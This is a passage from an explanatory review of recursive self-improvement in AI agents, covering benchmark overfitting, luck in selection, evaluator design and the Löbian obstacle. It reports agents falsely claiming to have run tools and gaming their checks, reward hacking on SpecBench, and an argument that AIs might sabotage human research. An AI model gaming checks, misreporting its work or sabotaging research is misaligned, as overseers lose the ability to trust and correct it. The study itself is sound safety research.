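The third experiment used TerminalBench-2, which has 89 long tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new harness solved 76.4% of them, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the hand-built harnesses the search started from, a difference of about one and a half tasks. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for both the search and the final test. They checked the harness code for task-specific text, but this check would miss a general-looking rule that happens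 to suit these tasks.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested for this problem on a later version of the benchmark, using different tasks for the search and the final test. The score rose from 63.3% to 64.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed at 72.1% with GPT-5.4, and fell from 54.4% to 53.0% with GPT-5.4 mini. The average was 63.2% both before and after. The paper concludes that the search had found shortcuts for particular tasks rather than better ways to design a harness.

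This seems to conflict with the DGM's results, which carried over to new tasks and models. The different starting points may explain much of this. The DGM's first agent lacked basic tools that help with almost any programming task. A harness that already solves 63% of a hard benchmark has fewer general faults left to fix, so a search is more likely to overfit the sample.

One remedy is to vary the sample more. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, so a change has to work for all of them. It measures the effect only on tasks kept out of the search, and adds five benchmarks that the first stage of the search never used.

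Models also have trouble writing reusable instructions for themselves. Many harnesses contain a library of *skills*, each a procedure with some code that the agent can load when needed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reports that on a benchmark for such libraries, skills written by people raised the share of tasks solved by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain.

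### Autoresearch

Autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, uses a similar loop to improve the training of a language model. It has three main files:

- One contains the data preparation and the evaluation, and nobody changes it during the search.
- One contains a small language model and the code that trains it. The agent can change anything in this file, including the model's architecture and size.
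- One contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes and revises.

The agent edits the training code, runs it for exactly five minutes, and checks the score. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of text it has not trained on. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits. Measuring per byte allows a fair comparison between models that split text into different units.

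*Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, reports that the agent can run about 12 five-minute experiments per hour, or roughly 100 overnight. The time limit keeps the comparison simple, but it favors changes that improve the score quickly. A larger model that would score better after a day of training may score worse after five minutes. Every experiment is also scored on the same evaluation, so the best score after a hundred attempts is probably partly due to luck.

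The agent cannot change the code that proposes changes. It improves a separate, much smaller model that is not used to run the experiments. If Karpathy revises the instructions after seeing the results, he is doing what a meta agent does in a hyperagent.

### How common are closed loops?

The survey by Chen and colleagues covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them by who checks the improvements:

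- A person reviews every change.
- An automatic score guides the changes, but people check the outcomes and decide what to put into use.
- The system makes, tests and applies its own changes without human review, which the survey calls a closed loop.

Nearly all the papers belong in the middle group. Closed loops are rare for every type of improvement the survey covers, from revising answers to AI research, where they are rarest. Chen and colleagues consider closed loops most consequential in systems that rewrite their own evaluator. Most systems that change their harness change only one part of it, inside a sandbox, and test the change on a fixed benchmark. The DGM could make individual changes during a run without approval, but its designers had chosen the tests and were monitoring the changes.

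These groups are approximate, because the survey sorted papers mainly by keywords in their titles and abstracts, and only one person corrected the results. The search also favored recent work, so 74% of the papers date from 2026. More importantly, the survey can't include unpublished work from the leading AI companies, which are likely to have the most advanced systems.

Most loops depend on tasks that a machine can check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 45 self-improving systems and found that 31 used a target such as software tests or an exact answer. The other 14 used a more open target, such as a reward from a simulated environment.

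The evidence that these systems work is often thin. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the final system on tasks not used to select it. Only 22% checked the results of two or more complete reruns, so in most cases a single lucky run could explain the gain. In the wider set of 114 studies that the paper coded, 26 claimed that the improvement procedure itself had become better. Only four of these gave the old and new procedures the same starting system and the same budget, the comparison needed to support the claim.

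## Do improvements make further improvements easier?

In the simplest model of self-improvement, each gain is *r* times as large as the one before. If *r* is below 1 and the first gain is *g*, the total approaches a limit:

*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + … = *g* / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 1, every step adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. If *r* is above 1, each step adds more than the last.

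In Yampolskiy's supercompiler example, the speed gains are 20% and then 3%, so *r* is 3/20, or 0.15. At that ratio, the third pass adds 0.45%, and the total approaches 20 / (1 − 0.15), or about 23.5%. This total adds the percentages. If each pass speeds up the already improved version, the gains multiply and the limit is about 24.3%. Yampolskiy calls the end state an attractor, a region that a system with feedback moves into and can't leave.

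The next table gives the total gain in percentage points when the first gain is 20.

| *r* | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 130 | 199 | 200 |
| 1 | 60 | 200 | 1,000 | None |
| 1.1 | 66 | 319 | 23,278 | None |

After three steps, a system that will level off looks much like one that won't. Most experiments with self-rewriting agents are short, and noise in their scores could easily hide the difference between 54 and 66.

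The ratio may also change. Suppose the *n*th gain is 20/*n*, so the gains are 20, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on. Every gain is smaller than the last, but the ratio rises toward 1 fast enough that the total has no limit. Reaching 100 points takes 83 steps and reaching 200 takes 12,367, so improvement without a limit can still be extremely slow.

The model counts steps, not the time they take. With *r* equal to 1, ten steps take 1,023 times as long as the first step alone if each step takes twice as long as the one before. If each step instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps take a total of twice as long as the first.

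### Programs that ran out of steam

The best-known early examples of leveling off are AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM, from the 1970s, started with elementary ideas about sets and looked for interesting mathematical concepts. It represented each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and used a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which changes to try. It rediscovered numbers and then prime numbers, but later it found little that was new. AM could not change its heuristics, so Lenat built Eurisko. Eurisko applied heuristics to other heuristics as well as to concepts, but its discoveries slowed too.

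Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why in a 1983 paper, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful mathematical concept. Heuristics are much longer in Lisp, and a small change to one usually produces nonsense. Eurisko therefore needed a new language in which heuristics were short. On this account, much of the programs' success came from the languages Lenat chose for them, and the programs did not find the next suitable language themselves.

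Hall finds it ironic that skeptics most often cite these two programs, which came closest to the kind of learning people wanted. He sees the same limit in genetic programming and attributes it to search. A program that builds on its discoveries has more possible combinations to try next. In a language with 64 instructions, there are about a billion programs of five instructions and about 10^18 of ten. Unless the system also gets better at choosing which combinations to try, each gain takes more searching than the last.

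Evolution faces the same difficulty, which Hall argues should have stopped it at single-celled life. Evolution continued, so there must be some way to keep narrowing the search as complexity grows. Hall suggests programmers could adapt this technique for software, but he does not identify it.

### Hall's threshold

Hall sets out three arguments for the skeptics' view that unlimited self-improvement is a "bootstrap fallacy":

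- Animals learn, but only up to a ceiling. Chimpanzees will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and people also settle into a stable understanding of the world instead of getting smarter at an ever faster rate.
- AI programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area defined in advance. The more general programs acquired new abilities only when somebody programmed them.
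- A fast learner has to make strong assumptions about what it will find. Strong assumptions restrict what it can learn and make it more likely to get stuck at a local maximum.

Hall answers that there may be a threshold, which he calls *universality*, above which a program can improve itself without limit. The failure of systems below the threshold would then not be evidence about systems above it. In a passage quoted by Yampolskiy, John von Neumann describes a similar threshold for machines that build other machines. He writes of a critical size below which each machine builds something simpler than itself and above which the process can become "explosive".

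Hall considers the scientific community the best evidence that such a threshold exists. Individual scientists forget, grow old and cling to favorite theories, but there is no obvious limit to what science as a whole can learn. The community also gets around the problem of strong assumptions, because different people make different ones and some will turn out to be right. If a machine can match one scientist, many such machines can match the community. Hall places the threshold near the level of a research scientist and expects a slow takeoff, because takeoff would require a whole community of machines.

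The argument makes a permanent ceiling less plausible, but it doesn't show that *r* is 1 or more. Science has kept growing partly because the number of scientists has kept growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. A community of machines of fixed size might therefore keep making discoveries forever, but at a falling rate.

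The STOP experiments suggest that there is at least a threshold for getting started, since GPT-4 improved its improver on average while GPT-3.5 made its own worse. They don't show whether there is a second threshold above which improvement never levels off.

### Good agents with poor descendants

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the Darwin Gödel Machine's better coders would also be better at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption. (The lead author is Wenyi Wang, whose earlier simulation relied on perfect scores.)

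In the Darwin Gödel Machine's search on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between an agent's score and the best score among its descendants was only 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 would be none. An agent's own score therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in its best descendant's score.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead rates an agent by its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The rating is the total number of tests they have passed divided by the total number they have taken.

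| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests passed by the agent itself | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Tests passed by its descendants | 10 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Clade rating | 16 of 50, or 32% | 28 of 50, or 56% |

In this example, a search guided by the agents' own scores would favor A, while HGM would usually pick B as the next parent. For each clade, HGM randomly draws a plausible success rate, given the tests so far, and picks the clade with the highest draw. Draws for clades with few tests vary widely, so HGM sometimes picks one of them, which gives it a chance to build a better record. Toward the end of the budget, the draws vary less and HGM concentrates on the clades with the best records.

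HGM also separates making agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives every new agent at least ten tasks, even one that fails the first nine. HGM assigns one task at a time, so it can drop a weak agent early. It makes a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power of 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so after 800 tests it has about 55 agents.

Wang and colleagues compared HGM with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent. All three started from the same agent, used the same language models and were limited to 800 tests each. The correlations in the table compare each method's rating of an agent with the best score among that agent's descendants, giving more weight to ratings based on more tests. For HGM, Wang and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of the rating, so that its scores would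 not count on both sides of the comparison.

| Method | Correlation, SWE-bench | Correlation, Polyglot | Best agent, SWE-bench | Best agent, Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | | | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

HGM's ratings were clearly better predictors on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, HGM's advantage depends on the weighting. If every rating counts equally, its correlation falls to 0.51, compared with 0.44 for SICA. HGM leads the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks out of 60 in the final SWE-bench scores. SICA also ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after using 45% of its budget.

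The savings in computing time are larger. HGM needed 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385.

In a longer run, HGM started from a better agent and used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. After 8,000 tests, the agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. The new agent narrowly beat SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, which solved 39.6% of those tasks with the same language model.

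This run used ten times as many tests as the shorter one but gained about half as many points, 8.2 instead of 16.7. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different sets of tasks, but it suggests that improvement is harder from a better starting point.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with the true clade ratings could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs takes no resources and that every rewrite takes the same amount. HGM uses only estimates of the true ratings. An agent can also get a high rating because it is good at editing code or because its code is easy to improve, and only the first would be recursive self-improvement.

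### Speeding up its own training

In all these searches, the language model stayed the same. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google that improved the training of the model it runs on. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, uses Google's language model, Gemini, to change them, and scores the results automatically.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel, a small program that multiplies matrices on Google's chips while Gemini trains. The kernel splits each multiplication into blocks, and the best block size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the size, using half of a set of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half for testing. The rule it found made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

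The two percentages differ so much because the kernel is a small part of training. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel took about 19% less time, so it must have accounted for about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%. To keep reducing training time, AlphaEvolve has to improve other parts of the process.

A second effect, which may matter more, is that optimizing such a kernel took days with AlphaEvolve, when it used to take engineers several months. But a faster kernel helps AlphaEvolve only after Google has used it to train a new model. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and estimate that each cycle of improvement takes months.

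Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, does not update the 1% figure. It reports that AlphaEvolve helps design the company's next chips, and that in two days it found better rules for managing a cache (fast temporary storage), a job that had taken people months. The payment company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gain may have been so much larger because Google's engineers had already heavily optimized their own code.

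### What the laboratories report

AI companies also use their models for ordinary research and programming. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures on how much this helps, all of them self-reported:

- Technical workers surveyed by the research organization METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview puts the gain at roughly 4 times.
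- Favaro and Clark of Anthropic report that engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster the models improve. An engineer can merge eight times as many lines without making eight times as much progress, especially if AI writes longer code or if experiments take as long as before. The OpenAI figure measures inputs to research rather than its results. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the reported gains hard to interpret but consider the upward trend clear.

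In the companies' tests, their models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

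1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a model of the same ability needs half the computing power to train. Both efficiency and effort roughly triple every year, so this number is about 1.
2. The increase in research effort that comes from better models. This is the least certain of the three.
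3. The increase in ability that comes from better algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. In the units of the formula, this number is 6.5.

The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use the reported productivity gains to estimate the actual figure at about 9%.

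AlphaEvolve's kernel can illustrate one turn of the loop. Cutting training time by 1% raises efficiency by about 1%, which is worth 0.065 points. At 9% per point, this adds about 0.6% to research effort, which eventually raises efficiency by another 0.6%. The product of these three rates corresponds to *r* and is about 0.6. With *r* at 0.6, the feedback would multiply the effect of a lasting boost to research by 1 / (1 − 0.6), or about 2.5.

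Progress can continue when the product is below 1, but it slows down unless people and chips are added from outside. Companies are currently adding both quickly.

The result is sensitive to the first number, which is how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite other estimates of this rate, and the next table shows the results of using them in the same formula, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

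| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point | Product of the three numbers at 9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 18% | 0.49 |
| 3 times | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5 times | 13% | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.23 |

With the highest estimate, the feedback would already be strong enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than this lately, because companies run many more coding models, and faster growth in effort lowers the return to research. If staff overestimate how much AI helps them, the 9% is also too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening now, but they don't rule one out in the near future because they find that the return has been rising.

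A product above 1 might not last. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI can reduce the cost of only one. However much AI improves, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary period above 1 a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with AlphaEvolve's kernels, and less with designing new architectures.

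*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the same problem with a *reproduction number*, like the one used for epidemics. This number is the boost that a small improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, improvements multiply from one generation of models to the next. In one version of the model, research gets harder without limit as the system nears the best that its current approach allows. If the reproduction number starts at 2 and the boost stays constant, the number falls below 1 halfway to that point.

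According to Burtsev, fast progress isn't evidence of a high reproduction number, since more chips and more researchers also speed up progress. A reproduction number above 1 can also be hard to notice at first. Improvements have to pass through a new model before they help with research, so the length of the development cycle limits how quickly they multiply. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double.

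Measuring a single company could also give the wrong answer, because companies learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Each would level off alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

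## How can a system tell that its replacement is better?

The models of accelerating improvement assume that a system can recognize an improvement. The puzzle wrapper compares two versions by running both on the same hundred puzzles. But the next version might also contain a new rule for comparing versions. If the old rule rates the old version higher and the new rule rates the new one higher, the wrapper would need a third standard to choose between them. That standard would have to stay fixed, or the wrapper would need another standard to evaluate changes to it.

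The chain of evaluators has to end somewhere, perhaps in a fixed test, a set of trusted examples or a person. A system could let its current evaluator approve the next one, but a faulty evaluator may approve another with the same fault.

### The luckiest of 80 versions

Even a fixed evaluator can pick the wrong version by chance. Suppose a system writes 80 equally good versions of itself, each with a 50% chance of solving any task, and tests each one on 60 tasks.

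1. On average, a version solves 30 tasks.
2. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.87 tasks, or 6.5 percentage points.
3. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of 80 is on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean.
4. The best version therefore appears to solve about 50 + 2.43 × 6.5 = 66% of tasks.

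Suppose a system tests 80 agents on 60 tasks each and keeps the one with the highest score. If every agent has a true success rate of 50%, the winner would score about 66% by luck, and the system would record a gain of 16 points although nothing had improved. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) also made 80 agents and tested most of them on no more than 60 tasks, but luck alone can't explain its result on SWE-bench. If no agent had been better than the first one, which scored 20%, the best score would have been about 33%, but it was 50%.

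A lucky score can also block later improvements. If the recorded score is 66%, a new version that really solves 58% of tasks has about one chance in nine of beating it. If the system retests the current version alongside the new one, the better version scores higher nearly four times out of five.

More tests reduce the error, but slowly.

| Tests per version | Standard deviation | Apparent score of the best of 80 |
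| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 66% |
| 240 | 3.2 points | 58% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 54% |
| 15,000 | 0.4 points | 51% |

To run fewer tests, Zhang and colleagues gave 140 extra SWE-bench tasks only to agents that had solved more than 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two. They then scored those agents on all 200 tasks. In the example above, the lucky version would solve 66% of the first 60 and about 50% of the rest, so its combined score would still be about 55%, while the 140 new tasks alone would give the right answer of about 50%.

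When a system picks the version with the highest score, that score is partly luck. Testing the winner on fresh problems helps correct for this and takes little extra computation, because the other versions don't have to attempt them. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), for example, evolves coding agents on 60 tasks and tests them on 166 others. But if a system starts using the second set to choose between versions, the highest score on that set will be partly luck too.

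Repeated runs on the same tasks average out the randomness in a language model's behavior, but they don't correct for a sample of tasks that happens to favor one version.

A system can also accept a change provisionally and undo it if later results are poor, as the success-story algorithm does. Undoing the change requires a copy of the old version and a running program that can restore it, and a system that replaces itself completely may leave neither.

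### Hidden tests in practice

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI that combines several of these remedies. One agent rewrites the code of a second agent, which does research on machine-learning and programming tasks. Every version of the research agent gets the same budget in dollars, so none can win by spending more. The research agent sees only public scores while it works. The system then grades the agent's final solutions on private data, averages the grades over several runs, and keeps a rewrite only if its average beats the best so far.

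In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Since the system chose versions by their private grades, the figure of 0.778 may partly reflect luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four other benchmarks that were not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. On two of them, however, the version from step 47 did better than the final version from step 85, even though the final version had a higher grade.

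Srikanth and colleagues also gave one of the discovered agents the job of rewriting, and it produced further accepted improvements. The most important question was whether it did this job better than the human-built agent, but they could not tell because the results were noisy and more runs would have cost too much. The gains in research ability are therefore better established than any gain in the ability to make improvements.

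### High scores without the ability

Running more tests reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. If a test rewards something other than the ability it is meant to measure, a longer search has more chances to find a version that exploits the difference. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) presents a theoretical result of this kind, in which the true score falls because the measured goal differs from the real one, even though the system never changes its goals.

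Zhang and colleagues saw such a case in a side experiment with the DGM. Their agents sometimes claimed to have run a tool, and even reported its output, when they had not run it. The researchers used the DGM to evolve agents without this fault and scored each agent from 0 to 2. One agent scored 2 after only two changes, but it had satisfied the check without fixing the fault. Another scored 1.67 and had reduced the problem, so a system that kept only the top scorer would have discarded the better agent. The checking code was hidden from the agents in this run, and they gamed the check more often when the code was visible.

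*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between passing tests and meeting their purpose. Its agents write other programs, such as compilers and databases, rather than rewriting themselves. The agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine those features as a real user would. In one search, an early compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search finally selected a program that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

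Deliberate exploits of this sort were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call any such gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, although part of it may exist because the features are hard to combine.

Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either.

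Safety scores have the same weakness. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that a self-evolved harness's perfect safety score was an artifact. The system had accepted changes based on their scores on the same tasks it was trying to improve on. In a test that deliberately removed the barriers protecting the evaluator, every score was a meaningless 100%.

Self-improvement can reduce gaming. On a type of task that AIDE² had not used for selection, the rate of gaming fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. AIDE² never selected directly for less gaming, but the private grades may have helped, because gaming the public score gains nothing unless the private grade also rises.

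### Löb's theorem

Proofs avoid both noise and gaming, as long as the axioms are true and describe the right goal. But a different problem arises when the replacement will also rely on proofs. Before accepting it, the old system has to prove that whatever the new one proves is true.

Let S be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if S proves "if S proves P, then P is true", then S already proves P. The argument goes as follows:

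1. Construct a sentence L that means "if S proves L, then P". Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can print its own text.
2. Suppose S proves L. Anyone can check a proof mechanically, so S also proves that it has proved L. Together, these two results give a proof of P. S can follow this reasoning too, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves P".
3. By assumption, S proves "if S proves P, then P". Combined with step 2, this gives "if S proves L, then P".
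4. That sentence is L itself, so S has now proved L.
5. S can also prove that it has proved L. With step 3, it follows that S proves P.

If S could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, with "0 = 1" as P, S would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

Suppose an old system, A, considers a successor, B. Both reason in S, and B acts only after proving that an action is safe.

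1. A can't check all of B's actions in advance, because B is supposed to find good actions that A would miss.
2. A therefore needs a general argument: B acts only if S proves the action safe, so the action is safe.
3. This argument requires A to prove "if S proves an action safe, then it is safe" for every possible action.
4. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. The general argument therefore gives A no new reason to trust B.

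*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* calls this the Löbian obstacle and traces it to a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A can get around it by adding an axiom that everything S proves is true. It can then trust a successor that uses S, but not one that also uses the new axiom. Each successor therefore has to reason in a weaker system than its predecessor, and if A starts with ten such axioms, none are left after ten replacements.

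The obstacle doesn't rule out every rewrite that requires a proof. A Gödel machine can show that a faster, equivalent routine is better without proving that its later theorems will be true, because it would prove the same theorems with either routine. A puzzle solver doesn't need such a proof either if each of its solutions is checked separately. The problem arises when a successor will reason in new ways and nobody will check the results.

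### Partial answers

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the aim as *Vingean reflection*, or trusting a future self to use its intelligence for the agent's current goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Standard decision theory helps little because it assumes an agent that already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and so would have nothing to learn from a smarter successor's reasoning.

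Assuming that the successor is right leads to the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. On the first day, it trusts that its future self will press the button, so it does nothing. It reasons the same way every day after that, so it never presses the button, and its belief that it will is false even though its beliefs are consistent.

The results described in *Embedded Agency* cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that accept any outcome above a threshold. An agent that always looks for the best outcome would need a stronger result.

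A different approach changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three rules that lead to Löb's theorem when a system can form self-referential sentences:

- If the system proves a statement, it can prove that it has proved it.
- If it proves P and also "if P, then Q", it proves Q, and it knows this about itself.
- It can prove the general statement that whatever it proves, it can prove that it proves.

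The paper shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent under these conditions, and it proposes two that remain consistent. Any logic that avoids the theorem must weaken at least one of the rules or restrict self-reference, so it loses some ability to reason about itself.

A third approach does not require certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* credits Christiano and colleagues with publishing a partial way around the obstacle in 2013, which uses probabilities instead of strict proof. In the paper's own design, a system trusts its successor only approximately and for a limited time. That may be enough in practice, but small risks add up. If each replacement has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that a hundred in a row are sound is only 37%.

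### Keeping the goal out of reach

Letting a system change its goals raises the same difficulty as letting it change its tests. *The Self-Improvement Problem* cites 2016 work on when a rational agent that can rewrite its own goals would preserve them. If the agent judges future outcomes by its present goals, as a Gödel machine does, it usually has a reason to keep those goals. If it judges them by whatever goals it will have later, it does best to adopt a goal that is always satisfied.

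Current systems mostly prevent agents from changing how the final choice between versions is made. Agents in the DGM can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, and AIDE² always keeps the version with the highest private grade. Zhang and colleagues also suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and stop the rest of the system.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) argues that agents that can't rewrite their own improvement procedure explore a narrower range of possibilities, and it credits systems that can, including hyperagents, with gains in several fields. But a system can rewrite that procedure, and gain some generality, without controlling its evaluator. Hyperagents rewrote their procedure while the tests stayed the same. In AIDE², the research agent's way of choosing among its own solutions changed repeatedly, while the rule for choosing among agents did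 not.

Once nearly every version passes a fixed test, the test can't distinguish a good version from a better one. Fixed tests also never reward an ability that nobody thought to test. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, but then scores from different times would no longer be comparable, and the tasks could drift away from what people need. The Cambridge system that replaces its evaluator at checkpoints is a compromise. A new evaluator has to do better on trusted examples, so those examples have to stay fixed.

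### Would an AI build its own successor?

AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal, according to *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It). Law professor Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that many would have good reason not to. The paper uses words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

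Salib starts from a standard argument for why advanced AI is dangerous to people. A very capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it reasons to gather resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to give it the right goals reliably. He points out that this also applies when the builder is an AI, so a more capable successor with different goals could threaten the AI that built it.

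Giving the replacement the same goal may not help. Suppose an AI gets a reward for every paper clip it makes. A copy with the same rule gets a reward for its own clips, so the two compete for metal. They could share a single reward, but training doesn't always produce a system that pursues what it was rewarded for. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal into clips, while its successor discovers that casting is faster and learns to value casting. The first AI would then count the successor as a failure, even though it makes more clips.

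Salib cites a real example of such a mismatch. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world where keys were always scarcer than chests. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, including those it had no use for.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk, and passing on its goals. In three of the six possible orders, it recognizes the risk before it can pass on its goals, so it pauses. In the other three, it has no reason to pause. Salib expects recognizing the risk to be the easiest ability and passing on goals the hardest, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved the problem of passing on goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability,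 at least if the AIs have any say. He also thinks AIs could avoid an arms race more easily than people could, for instance by showing one another their code.

One objection is that many improvements don't change a system's goals. An AI could run on faster processors or use better tools without training a new model. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low risk, but warns that a large increase in speed alone might change a system's priorities.

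Others doubt that the AI needs a complete solution before it starts. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that an AI could first build a slightly more capable successor that it can still trust. According to *does the hardness of ai alignment undermine foom*, the extra power may also be worth the risk of losing some goals. Suppose an AI can achieve 10 units of its goal by itself, while a successor would achieve 100 if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor achieves more on average if the chance that it shares the goal is above 10%.

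Restraint also has to be nearly universal, because if 99 AIs refuse to build a successor and one goes ahead, the successor will exist. Salib acknowledges that people may build it too, though he thinks AIs might sabotage human research to prevent this.

His argument covers only systems that act on goals of their own, and he explicitly excludes tools that people use to improve AI. The DGM and AIDE² rewrite code because a programmed loop makes them do it, and the language models inside them do not change, so the fact that these systems produce successors doesn't test his prediction.
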